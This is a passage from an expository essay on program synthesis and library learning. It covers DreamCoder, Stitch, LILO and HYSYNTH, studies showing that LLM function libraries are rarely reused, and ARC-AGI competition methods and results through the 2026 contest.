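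The 50-function language from the grid puzzle shows why a library could help so much. Searching all its chains of ten steps would take about 3,100 years at a million tests a second. Suppose a system has learned two five-step functions from easier tasks, and the ten-step program it needs is one of them followed by the other. The library now has 52 functions and the program is only two calls long, so the search has to cover just

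$$52^2 = 2{,}704$$

two-call candidates, which takes under three milliseconds.

The two new functions also add choices at every step. There are now $52^5$, or 380 million, five-step chains instead of 312.5 million, so finding a five-step program that uses neither new function takes up to 22% longer. If the learner had added fifty useless functions instead, the search would take 32 times as long. A library learner therefore has to choose carefully what to add.

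### How DreamCoder works

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the system that most later work uses for comparison. The system starts with a small set of basic functions and typically 100 to 200 practice tasks, then repeats three phases.

In the wake phase, it tries to solve the tasks. For each one, it enumerates programs, starting with those a neural network ranks as most probable given the examples. It runs every candidate and keeps the best programs that work, up to five per task.

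In the abstraction phase, it looks for code that the solutions share and adds the most useful pieces to the library. It tries to minimize

$$L(\text{library}) + \sum_{x}\Big[L(P_x \mid \text{library}) + L(x \mid P_x)\Big]$$

where $x$ runs over the solved tasks and $P_x$ is a program for task $x$ that may call the library's functions. This is the minimum description length formula with the cost of the library added. When a task has exact outputs, the last term is zero, because only programs that reproduce the examples count as solutions.

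Whether a new function is worth adding to the 50-function language depends on how often programs call it and how many other calls they contain. A five-step fragment takes 28.2 bits. Defining it as a function takes those 28.2 bits once, plus about 5.7 bits per call. The total gets longer if programs call the function only once, but about 17 bits shorter if they call it twice. Adding a 51st function also makes every other call about 0.03 bits longer, which outweighs the 17-bit saving if the programs contain more than about 590 other calls.

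Shared code is often hard to see. For example, one program might double every number in a list and another might subtract one from every number. Written with basic recursion, both walk through the list and build a new one, but this common part is mixed in with the arithmetic. DreamCoder therefore searches many equivalent ways of writing each program. This example has about $10^{14}$ of them, but DreamCoder takes only minutes to build a data structure that represents them all with a million nodes by storing common pieces only once. The shared part turns out to be `map`, a widely used function that applies any given operation to each element of a list.

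The third phase, dreaming, trains the neural network. A hundred tasks are far too few for this, so DreamCoder assembles random programs from its library, runs them to create new tasks, solves those tasks, and trains the network to predict the solutions. Half of the training data comes from these invented tasks and half from real ones. The invented tasks get better as the library improves. In a drawing domain, the random programs mostly produced simple line segments at first and elaborate patterns after twenty rounds.

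Ellis and colleagues describe the difficulty of the search as roughly breadth raised to the power of depth, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of plausible choices at each step. The library reduces the depth but adds breadth, which the network then reduces.

### What DreamCoder learned

The clearest example of a learned function that people recognize comes from list-processing tasks. DreamCoder first learned `filter`, which keeps the elements of a list that pass some test. It used `filter` to build a function for the largest element, and used that to build one for the $n$th largest. After six rounds it could sort a list with five calls, by taking the $n$th largest element for $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. This is probably a slow way to sort, but it is easy to follow. Written with only the original functions, the same program needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues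 estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than $10^{72}$ years. DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes using the library.

DreamCoder also edited text, drew pictures, built towers of blocks, described text patterns such as phone numbers, fitted curves, and learned physical laws and elementary recursive functions. Ellis and colleagues trained it on 128 generated text-editing tasks and tested it on 108 problems from a 2017 synthesis competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, and its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. The competition's best system had solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors per problem, and DreamCoder reached 84.3% with the same resources. The competition supplied a different hand-made set of functions for each problem, whereas DreamCoder used one learned library for all of them.

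Both sleep phases contributed. Ellis and colleagues removed the network in one version and library learning in another, and the full system solved the most unseen tasks in every domain. The differences were largest for drawings and towers, where the full system solved nearly all the test tasks and no other version or rival method solved more than 60%. Deeper libraries, in which functions call other learned functions, were also associated with more solved tasks (a correlation of 0.79). This is weaker evidence than the removals, since library depth and the number of solved tasks both rise during training.

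The physics experiment resembles the test of Ruthenis's idea suggested earlier, in which researchers compress data from a field with known laws and check whether textbook concepts appear. Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder numerical data generated from 60 formulas on physics cheat sheets, along with basic arithmetic and list functions. After eight rounds it had found programs for 93% of the formulas. Its library included vector addition, the dot product and a general inverse-square law, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. But the library diagram that Chaudhuri reproduces also contains functions that physicists would not name. These are fragments that several laws happen to share, and the only available label for them is a formula, such as $2a/b$.

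So compression produced textbook concepts along with some clutter. The concepts are encouraging, but they were easier to find because people had already chosen what to measure and had written the laws compactly in terms of those same concepts. Learning from raw observations would be a much harder test.

DreamCoder also needed a lot of computation. In one experiment, it started with little more than the functions of a 1959 programming language and solved all 20 introductory programming exercises it was given. It also reinvented much of the standard toolkit of functional programming, including `map` and `filter`, but the experiment took about five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that they chose problems with crisp symbolic solutions, that most real data is messier, and that common sense and natural language would require much more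 innovation. DreamCoder's library for list processing had only about 20 functions, so these results provide very little evidence about a program of 100 million lines.

### Faster compression

The abstraction phase was a serious bottleneck, because the number of ways to rewrite a program grows exponentially. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, presented a faster method called Stitch, which builds the new function directly. Their example uses three small programs, here in ordinary notation:

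```
3 + (2 + 4) * 2
3 + 4 * (3 + x)          for each x in a list
2 * (3 + x * (2 + 1))
```

Stitch starts with a blank and fills it in step by step. The partial function `3 + ?` fits somewhere in all three programs, and so does the more specific `3 + a * b`. Filling in a blank never increases the number of places where a function fits, so Stitch can calculate the most that any completion of a partial function could save. If this is less than the best complete function already saves, Stitch discards that partial function and all its completions. Here it selects `f(a, b) = 3 + a * b`, and the first program becomes `f(2 + 4, 2)`.

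On problems from DreamCoder's own experiments, Stitch ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's compressor and used about a hundredth of the memory. It compressed the programs at least as well in four of the five domains. In the fifth, list processing, it sometimes did worse because the basic version of Stitch cannot learn functions such as `map` that take other functions as inputs. On eight much larger sets, each containing 250 drawing or tower programs, Stitch took between a fifth of a second and a minute on average, and the functions it learned made unseen programs from the same sets 2.6 to 11.6 times shorter. DreamCoder's compressor found no functions in any of these sets, even with hours of running time and 256 GB of memory.

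Stitch compares programs as they are written, so on its own it misses that, because the order of addition doesn't matter, `2 + 1` and `1 + 3` both have the form `x + 1`. *babble* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) solved this by letting people supply equations for a domain. The system compactly represents all the programs that the equations make equivalent and looks for common patterns among them.

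One example shows how fragile the purely textual approach can be. In a small set of drawings, some polygons carried a pointless instruction to scale them by 1. Removing these instructions shortened the original programs from 208 syntax elements to 196. But the best compressed version grew from 72 elements to 81, because scaled and unscaled polygons no longer looked alike. With an equation stating that any figure equals itself scaled by 1, babble got back to 72.

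babble compressed DreamCoder's problems better than DreamCoder did and was 10 to 100 times faster. On a set of 250 drawings of gadgets, it reduced 35,713 syntax elements to 6,798 without equations, in 75 seconds, and to 5,037 with them, in 82 seconds. However, someone has to write the equations, and this domain needed 17.

Neither project tested whether people could read the results. Cao and colleagues point out that babble found a function for drawing scaled polygons, which matches human intuition, but they leave readability to future user studies. The functions also have names like `f0`.

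### Giving the functions names

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) tried to solve the naming problem with a language model. The system works in a loop. A language model reads an English description of each task and proposes programs, an enumerative search looks for solutions the model missed, and Stitch extracts shared functions. A language model is then given each new function with examples of its use, and writes a name and a short description.

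In one string-editing run, Stitch extracted a function called `fn_42` that matches a, e, i, o or u, and the model named it `vowel_regex`. Because the model named functions one at a time and had access to its earlier choices, it could then identify a more complicated function, which used "not `vowel_regex`", as one that replaces consonants. Calling it a consonant replacer is sensible, but accurate only if the text contains nothing but letters, because "not a vowel" also matches a digit or a comma.

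Grand and colleagues tested how much the names helped by switching parts of LILO on and off. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| | String editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model with unnamed functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model with named functions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
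| Language model and enumeration, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Full LILO | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |
| DreamCoder with language guidance | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |

Adding unnamed functions made the language model worse in all three domains, by 23 points in string editing. (The paper's text gives 30.6 points, which compares the best runs instead of the averages.) Grand and colleagues suspect that rewriting the example programs with functions like `fn_42` obfuscated them. This is a problem for the hope that compression alone will produce readable code, because the compressed programs were shorter but harder to use for a model that relied on names.

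With names, the model regained 9.7 of the lost points in string editing and 2.3 of 2.9 in the scene domain, but none in drawing. It still did no better in any domain than it had with no library. Full LILO did best overall, but most of its advantage over a language model with enumeration and no library was in drawing, where its results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 22 points).

The libraries looked much more useful when Grand and colleagues replaced the language model with a plain enumerative search, which used the final libraries under a fixed time limit. With only the original functions, the search solved 22% of string-editing tasks, 29% of scene tasks and 1% of drawing tasks. With LILO's library it solved 64%, 93% and 41%, and with DreamCoder's it solved 42%, 92% and 31%. Function names could affect this test only indirectly, by changing which solutions the language model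 had found earlier. In the versions that didn't use enumeration during learning, naming raised scores on this test slightly in the string-editing and scene domains and lowered them in drawing, always by less than the variation between runs.

Some of the names were poor or wrong. The model gave two functions that draw polygons names about moving and rotating in a loop, which describe how the functions work but not what they draw. It also described one of them as doubling a length that stays constant. When a description was right for one function, the model tended to reuse it for later ones where it was ambiguous or false. Grand and colleagues think such mistakes may explain why naming didn't help with drawing.

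This partly answers Juliano's question of whether labeling synthesized code would require general AI, since models from 2023 could often do it. But by Wentworth's argument about labels, a wrong description is arguably worse than a meaningless name like `fn_34`, because it can mislead readers. The experiment also measured only how well names helped a language model write code. Names that help a model may also help people understand the code, but showing that would require a test with human readers.

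### Using a language model only to guide the search

A language model can also help without writing the final program or a lasting library. GPT-4o's ten failed attempts at an ARC puzzle, mentioned earlier, still contained useful information about which functions the solution needed. The correct program recolors each gray object to match a neighboring single cell. Nearly all the attempts used the right functions for changing a color and finding a neighbor, and none used irrelevant ones such as `move` or `rotate`.

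Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *HYSYNTH*, turned such failures into guidance. Their system counts how often each grammar rule appears in the model's attempts and converts the counts into probabilities. It adds a small amount to every count so that no probability is zero. The cost of a program $P$ is then

$$\text{cost}(P) = \sum_{R \text{ in } P} -\log p(R)$$

where $R$ runs over the rules used to write it. This is again a description length, but in a language adjusted to the task at hand, where likely rules are short. The search tries cheap programs first and builds larger ones out of smaller ones. If several programs give identical outputs on all the examples, it keeps only one.

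Querying the language model at every step would suit this kind of search poorly, because the search uses the same fragment in thousands of larger programs, while the model's output would depend on which program it was given. Fixed rule costs avoid this problem. For the gray-object puzzle, they reduced the number of programs tried from about 450,000 to 220,000 and the time from four and a half minutes to one minute. On 299 tasks involving grids, arrays of numbers, and text, HYSYNTH solved 58%, against 40% for unguided search and 2% for the language model alone.

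Counting how often each rule appears in the model's attempts loses information about where the rule belongs. If every attempt ends by adding a period, this is good evidence about the last step only. Rules that the model never used also come so late in the search order that the search may not reach them. *NARCISSUS* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, August 2026) addresses both problems. The system keeps the model's attempts as syntax trees and repairs or blanks out the parts that break the grammar. It prefers a rule if attempts with the same surrounding code continue that way, if the rule rebuilds a fragment that many attempts contain, and if the resulting program is about as long as the attempts. It also gives every rule a minimum score so that the search can still reach it.

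The difference was largest when the model's attempts were poor. On 587 tasks that manipulate binary numbers, unguided search solved 302. Search guided by rule counts solved only 102 or 57, depending on the search method, while Narcissus solved 350. HYSYNTH itself draws about 100 attempts per task, which covers more of the grammar and makes this failure less likely. On 100 ARC tasks, Narcissus solved 40, rule counts solved 10 or 12, and unguided search solved 4. The model's own attempts solved 13 when restricted to the DSL. With good attempts from GPT-4o, Narcissus's advantage could almost disappear. Using one of the two search methods, Narcissus solved 49 of 70 text-editing tasks and rule counts solved 48, although Narcissus generally found solutions sooner.

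Narcissus also builds a small library for each task by turning fragments that recur in the attempts into new rules. These rules helped little on their own. On 100 text-editing tasks, a plain search with the fragments solved 28, about as many as a search guided by rule counts, while the full system solved 42. Narcissus discards the fragments after each task, but Hinnerichs and colleagues suggest keeping them as a growing library.

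This division of labor is good for transparency. The final program is in a known DSL, and the language model influences the search only through a table of costs or a few short programs, which a person could inspect. How the model produced them remains hidden, but a person can reconstruct why the search tried one program before another without knowing that.

### How often language models reuse their own functions

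Many recent systems replace the symbolic compressor with a language model that writes, stores and retrieves reusable functions. Their creators usually report higher scores with a library than without one. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) checked whether two such systems reused the functions they had stored.

The first, LEGO-Prover, turns mathematical proofs in English into formal proofs that a computer can check. One part of the system writes proofs, while another proves and modifies lemmas, small results meant for use in many proofs. The system stored more than 20,000 lemmas in its published experiments. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined the released logs of successful attempts and found that only 1,233 lemmas had appeared in the material given to the proof writer. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. When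 they searched only for lemma names, in case the model had edited the text, they found six reused lemmas.

The second system, TroVE, answers mathematics questions by writing Python. After a test on 3,201 questions, its final libraries contained 15 functions. Only two of them helped produce correct answers to later questions, `is_perfect_square` once and `is_prime` twice. A language model could write either function from scratch in a few lines.

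Removing reuse did little harm in experiments by Berlot-Attwell and colleagues. When they gave LEGO-Prover a separate library for each problem, so that it couldn't carry lemmas over, it solved one fewer problem in a test of 12. TroVE did better without its library in three of the four subjects they tried, significantly so in two. They suspected that the original gains came from repeated attempts and correcting mistakes.

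Counting only exact copies might be unfair, because LEGO-Prover's creators had already said that many stored lemmas are not directly reusable but serve as helpful examples. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) tested this with newer models by measuring how much of a lemma would have to change for it to appear in a proof. None of the models reused a lemma word for word, but retrieved lemmas resembled parts of the resulting proof more closely than other stored lemmas did, so the model was using them. Retrieved lemmas had no advantage, however, when the study counted only lemmas that resembled parts of at least two proofs. The model apparently wrote lemmas for one problem and used them for that problem.

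The same study found a simpler explanation for the higher scores. LEGO-Prover does much more work per attempt than the simple prompting method it was compared with, costing about 6 times as much with GPT-4o and 14 times as much with o3-mini. With 50 attempts each on a fifth of the test problems, GPT-4o solved 29.3% using LEGO-Prover and 23.1% using simple prompting. With equal budgets, LEGO-Prover's score fell to 23.8%. On the full test set with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, LEGO-Prover solved 25.8% and simple prompting solved 35.9% with equal attempts. With equal budgets, LEGO-Prover's score fell to 17.5%.

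Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, reached a similar conclusion about the other system, TroVE. Its creators had reported 20% accuracy, against 12% for a version without a library. When Sesterhenn and colleagues gave both versions 15 attempts per question, the one without a library scored 24%. They also corrected an error in how TroVE chose its final answer, which raised its score to 25%. The remaining one-point difference was not significant.

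A library helps an enumerative search much more than it helps a language model, which helps explain why these results differ from DreamCoder's. In the 50-function language, replacing five steps with one reduces the number of candidates by a factor of $50^4$, or 6.25 million. A language model that already knows how to test for prime numbers saves only a few words by calling a library function. The tasks also differ, since drawings and block towers repeat the same shapes, whereas Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the mathematics questions are too diverse to share much beyond what standard Python libraries already contain. These results therefore don't show that language models cannot reuse code. All the tests used models well behind today's, and reuse would help far more in a large software project where hundreds of places need the same unusual function.

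Still, the findings matter for readability as well as performance. The argument that large programs can be readable depends on people being able to learn a function once and recognize it wherever it appears. Someone who studied all 15 of TroVE's functions would have benefited in only three of 3,201 questions. The same issue arises with other systems that store code written by a language model, such as Eric Pang's ARC solver and the Minecraft agent Voyager. A high score alone doesn't show that the library was responsible.

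Berlot-Attwell and colleagues recommend symbolic compression of the kind LILO uses, because prompting alone does not seem to produce general functions. However, according to Sesterhenn and colleagues, a 2024 study by Li and Ellis (DreamCoder's lead author) found that training a language model further and sampling many programs from it significantly outperformed LILO. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues want future experiments to include equal computing budgets, direct counts of reuse, and a set of artificial tasks generated from a known library. Researchers would then know in advance which functions were worth learning and could check whether a system had found them.

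## Results of the ARC puzzle competitions

Entrants in the ARC competitions submit a finished system, which then has to solve puzzles that none of them has seen, whereas researchers who build library learners mostly choose their own test tasks. The contests began in 2020. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version of the puzzles, reports that the prize money grew from $20,000 in the first contest to $1.1 million in 2024. Some entrants write programs, some predict the answer grids directly, and some do both, so the results allow an unusually direct comparison of the two approaches. They provide much less evidence about whether large programs stay readable, because a program for one puzzle is usually short.

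### Which puzzles a score refers to

ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, is considerably harder for machines. Chollet and colleagues report that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and that at least two members of the public solved each test task in ARC-AGI-2.

The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three test sets of 120 tasks each:

- Anyone can download the public evaluation set, so developers can study it while they build their systems.
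- The semi-private set is hidden, but some of it may have leaked, because the organizers have shown it to commercial models running on other companies' servers. It supplies the live leaderboard on Kaggle, the website that hosts the contest.
- The private set has never left the organizers' control and decides the final ranking.

Kaggle calls its live leaderboard the "public leaderboard", although the tasks behind it are hidden. A score on the public evaluation set is much weaker evidence than a score on either hidden set.

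Small differences between scores also mean little. If a system would solve 87% of such tasks in the long run, its score on a random set of 120 has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{120}} \approx 0.031$$

or about three percentage points, so a result anywhere between 81% and 93% would be unsurprising.

### Chollet's case for guided search

Chollet proposed combining deep learning with program search because he did not expect either to solve ARC alone. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, argued that deep learning was not enough and presented program synthesis as the way forward. In Chollet's view, neural networks are good at quick, approximate judgments but need many examples. Program search can find an exact rule from two or three examples, but there are too many candidate programs to try. In his proposal,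 a network picks out the programs worth testing, much as a chess player uses intuition to choose the few moves worth calculating.

If a network could narrow the choice to five functions at each step in the 50-function language from the first section, a ten-step search would cover $5^{10}$ programs, or about 9.8 million. It would take ten seconds instead of 3,100 years. The network would have to be very reliable, though. If its shortlist omitted the right function just one time in twenty, all ten right functions would be shortlisted only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$).

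The first solvers used unguided search. Johan Wind, who won the 2020 contest, wrote more than a hundred grid functions by hand, and his system tried short chains of them. It solved about 20% of the private tasks. Nearly all the other leading entries also used brute-force search, and at least one entry solved each of 49% of the private tasks. This was partly a weakness of the benchmark, because blind search with the right building blocks could solve about half of a test intended to measure general reasoning. The best single system still scored only 33% on the private tasks when the 2024 contest began.

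### Thousands of Python programs

In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, to write about 5,000 candidate Python programs for each puzzle. His system ran them all on the demonstrations, picked the 12 most promising, showed the model where each had gone wrong, and collected about 3,000 attempted repairs. It then took a vote among the programs that reproduced the demonstrations. The method solved 50% of a sample of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, and a later run on the semi-private set scored a little over 40%.

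The method used no hand-written DSL, and every answer came from a program that a person could read. But it was very wasteful, as each doubling of the number of programs added only about three percentage points to the score. At that rate, going from 50% to the 85% needed for the grand prize would have taken nearly 12 more doublings, or about 26 million programs per puzzle. Better models and better feedback raised the score much more efficiently.

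In the comparison discussed earlier, Li, Hu and colleagues used much smaller networks. They found that a network trained to write programs and one trained to predict grids solved substantially different sets of puzzles, which made the two approaches easy to combine. Their system first searches for a program that reproduces all the demonstrations, then falls back on direct prediction if it runs out of time. It solved nearly 57% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks. Even the direct-prediction network depended on code in a sense, because it was trained on grids produced by Python scripts, most of which a language model had written.

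ARC Prize, the foundation that has run the contest since 2024, sorted that year's new methods into program synthesis guided by deep learning, test-time training for direct prediction, and combinations of the two. The ARChitects won with test-time training and scored 53.5% on the private set. MindsAI, which also used test-time training, scored 55.5% but was ineligible for the prize because it did not publish its code.

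Weeks later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. It wrote out long chains of reasoning in words and then gave the grid, without producing a program that a computer could run. Chollet and colleagues are willing to call such a chain a "natural language program", but some are so long that few people would read them to check one small grid. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, while the company's more deliberate Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

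### Why test-time training won in 2025

ARC-AGI-2 replaced the first version in the 2025 contest, and scores fell sharply. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, came first with 24.03% on the private set, ahead of the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%. All three used direct prediction and adapted their networks to the test puzzles. NVIDIA reports that NVARC started from a language model with only four billion parameters. ARC Prize (2025) credits NVARC's success to large amounts of synthetic training data and an improved version of the ARChitects' 2024 method.

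Training a network on three demonstrations sounds hopeless, but a system can make many exercises out of them. It hides the output of one demonstration and trains the network to predict it from the other two, which gives three exercises. Each of these can appear in eight orientations, by rotation and reflection, and the system can also swap the ten colors in any of $10!$ ways, as long as it swaps them consistently throughout the puzzle. In principle this gives

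$$3 \times 8 \times 10! \approx 87 \text{ million}$$

different exercises, of which the system uses a small sample. The rule may change in the process. The invented puzzle in the first section says to flip a shape left to right, but if someone turns every grid by 90 degrees, the rule becomes to flip it top to bottom. The network has to work out the current version from the demonstrations in front of it, which is exactly the skill it needs for the test.

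The same trick partly makes up for a disadvantage of direct prediction, namely that the solver can't test a predicted grid on the demonstrations. In their account of the contest, the ARChitects describe choosing among candidate answers with a "product of experts". The system shows the network the puzzle in several forms and multiplies the probabilities it gives to a candidate $y$:

$$\text{score}(y) = \prod_i p_i(y)$$

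where $p_i(y)$ is the probability when the puzzle appears in its $i$th form. Suppose one candidate gets probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.6 in three forms, and another gets 0.4 each time. The first has the higher average, but the second wins, with a product of 0.064 against 0.036. A grid that looks right from only some angles probably rests on an accident of the presentation. This is a useful check, but weaker than running a program on the demonstrations, because a network can also be consistently wrong.

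The contest's hardware limits probably explain much of why this beat writing programs. Entries run without internet access, so they can't call a commercial model, and they have 12 hours for 240 tasks, or three minutes per task. A small model that fits on the contest's machines can't write thousands of good programs in that time. Checking programs also helps little if none of them is right. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes three months spent on Python programs for ARC-AGI-2, which ended with a score of 1.67% on the semi-private set, or about two puzzles out of 120.

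By the end of 2025, several program-writing systems that used commercial models had scored higher than NVARC on the semi-private set, at up to 150 times the cost per puzzle. NVARC's victory therefore shows that test-time training worked best with a small model and three minutes, but not that direct prediction was the better approach in general.

### Evolving programs in Python and in English

These systems share a refinement loop, in which a language model writes candidate solutions to one puzzle, the system tests them on the demonstrations, and the model uses the results to write better ones.

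SOAR, by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, also trains the language model on its own attempts, including failed ones. A program that produces the wrong grids for one puzzle is still correct for a puzzle whose outputs are those grids, so SOAR can use it as a training example without human help. SOAR reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks with open models and no hand-made DSL, and won second prize among the contest's papers. But the Trelis experiments extended SOAR to ARC-AGI-2 and scored 1.67%, which suggests that the method did not transfer easily to harder puzzles under the contest's limits.

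Eric Pang's system also writes Python, and it keeps useful programs in a library to use when it starts a new puzzle. With xAI's Grok 4 as the proposer, it scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 26% on ARC-AGI-2, on the semi-private sets, at about $4 per ARC-AGI-2 task. Given the experience with LEGO-Prover and TroVE, one would want to see a run without the library, at equal cost, before crediting the library with these scores.

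Jeremy Berman scored high on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 by evolving Python functions. In 2025 he switched to plain English instructions, because many rules in ARC-AGI-2 are easy to state in words but awkward to code. The new system, which also used Grok 4, scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, at about $30 per ARC-AGI-2 task.

English instructions may well be easier to read than Python, especially for people who don't program, but a language model has to carry them out. An instruction such as "extend each line until it meets an obstacle" doesn't define an obstacle, so the result depends on the model's interpretation. A person who reads a Python program can work out exactly which grid it will produce, whereas a reader of Berman's instructions has to trust that the model followed them. His instructions are partly decomposable, since each step has a meaning, but they are simulatable only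 if the reader interprets every word as the model does.

The best refinement system that ARC Prize verified in 2025, from the company Poetiq, returned to generating code. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes how it works. The underlying model writes a program for the puzzle, and Poetiq's harness runs it, checks the output, has the model fix errors, and combines several independent runs. On ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set, the harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to about $31. Over 120 tasks, the extra cost is roughly $3,600 for 28 more solved puzzles, or about $130 each.

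This was still better value than letting the model reason for longer. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45% and cost $77.16 per task. Both systems came from the same family of models, so the comparison is reasonably fair, and it suggests that writing and running code helped in a way that more reasoning in words did not. Poetiq reported a similar gain with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about twice the cost.

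Some of these gains may come from familiarity with ARC. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the instructions did not mention ARC or say which number stood for which color, yet the model's reasoning used the correct color names. ARC Prize concluded that the model had probably been trained on a lot of ARC data, and that a model can "overfit" even to hidden tasks if they closely resemble the public ones. Nobody knows how many points this familiarity adds. It affects both program-writing and direct prediction, so it matters less for comparing them than for judging how unfamiliar the puzzles were.

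### Very small networks

The 2025 paper prizes also went to papers on networks far smaller than large language models. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has seven million parameters. It keeps a draft of the answer grid and a separate set of numbers for its intermediate work. In each of up to 16 steps, it updates these numbers several times and then uses them to revise the draft. TRM solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 8% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

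CompressARC, the 76,000-parameter network from the first section that trains on a single puzzle, is smaller still. Its parameters start as random numbers, and it uses no data except the puzzle. Training takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one gaming graphics card. CompressARC solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2's.

Other researchers have extended this approach. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2026) treated each grid as an image and trained an ordinary vision network only on ARC data, with further training at test time. The network scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half. The 67 cents covered all 400 public evaluation tasks, or less than a fifth of a cent per task. The same approach scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

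These results challenge a simple version of Chollet's argument, because they show that a network can learn an exact rule from very little data without searching through explicit programs. Chollet and colleagues would count the training itself as a search for a program, but nobody can inspect TRM to see whether it has learned "take the largest shape" or "take the shape with the most common color", and its small size doesn't help much. The weak scores on ARC-AGI-2, where puzzles usually combine several rules, also fit the finding of Li, Hu and colleagues that writing programs is better for combining concepts.

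### The contest of 2026

The 2026 contest was the last to use ARC-AGI-2, so according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the grand prize would go to the top score even if it fell short of the target, which was again 85% on the private set within Kaggle's limits. By then, hybrid systems had come much closer to 85% on the semi-private set. A solver by Johan Land scored 72.9% at $38.99 per task. It produced separate candidates by reasoning in text, looking at images and writing code, then gave all the reasoning to a judge model, which compared the candidates in a single long prompt. The judge sometimes picked a correct answer that only a minority of the candidates had reached, which a simple vote can't do.

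ARC Prize announced the contest's results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. The winning score had risen by 67 percentage points in a year. The entries ran on machines without internet access.

Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes how Chen's system finds its answers, so it is unclear which of the two approaches won. Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which could cover writing programs, direct prediction or a mixture. ARC Prize describes Tufa Labs' entry in the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest as an agent that writes code, but the team may well use a different method for grid puzzles. Chen's 91.25% is therefore evidence that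 an offline system can solve ARC-AGI-2, but not yet evidence for or against program synthesis. The rules require winners to publish their code, so readers can check which approach the winning system uses.

The best-documented system with a comparable score does write programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes independent agents, each with its own workspace, that write and test transformation programs for a puzzle. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate outputs. The best submission scored 87.22 on Kaggle's live leaderboard, using four L4 graphics processors for 12 hours. The standard error is about three points and the test sets differ, so there is no good reason to think this system was worse than Chen's.

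Frieder's account also helps explain why program-writing did so much better than in 2025. The agents use an open language model with 176 billion parameters, 44 times as many as NVARC's. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model would take up 352 gigabytes, but the four processors have only 96 gigabytes of memory between them. Frieder removed some of the model's experts (specialized parts, only a few of which work on any given word) and stored the others at three bits per parameter. At three bits, even the full model would take up only 66 gigabytes. The project also trained a small auxiliary model to speed up writing, and one submission used a model further trained by trial and error. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score.

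A contest entry can now do roughly what required a commercial model in 2025, at about the contest's old price. NVARC's entry cost $0.20 per task, or $48 for 240 tasks. Frieder's run had similar limits and should cost about the same, less than a hundredth of what Poetiq's harness cost.

The program for each puzzle is code that a person can read and rerun. But the refiner can revise the program's output, and if the submitted grid differs from that output, the program no longer explains the answer. The agents' workspaces contain at least a partial record of the search, but the proposer is as opaque as any large language model.

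### Searching with little or no neural network

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, an entry in which every part is readable and there is no neural network. It searches for programs that compress a puzzle's examples, in the spirit of the minimum description length principle, and improves them by evolutionary search. Hand-written pattern-matchers for basic concepts, rather than a language model, suggest which changes to try. AlexNot keeps many competing programs, so it ends up with a rough probability for each possible answer instead of a single guess.

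AlexNot scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set, or 16 of 120 tasks. Each task takes about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costs $0.000035. Poetiq spent $31 on one task, which would cover nearly 900,000 attempts by AlexNot.

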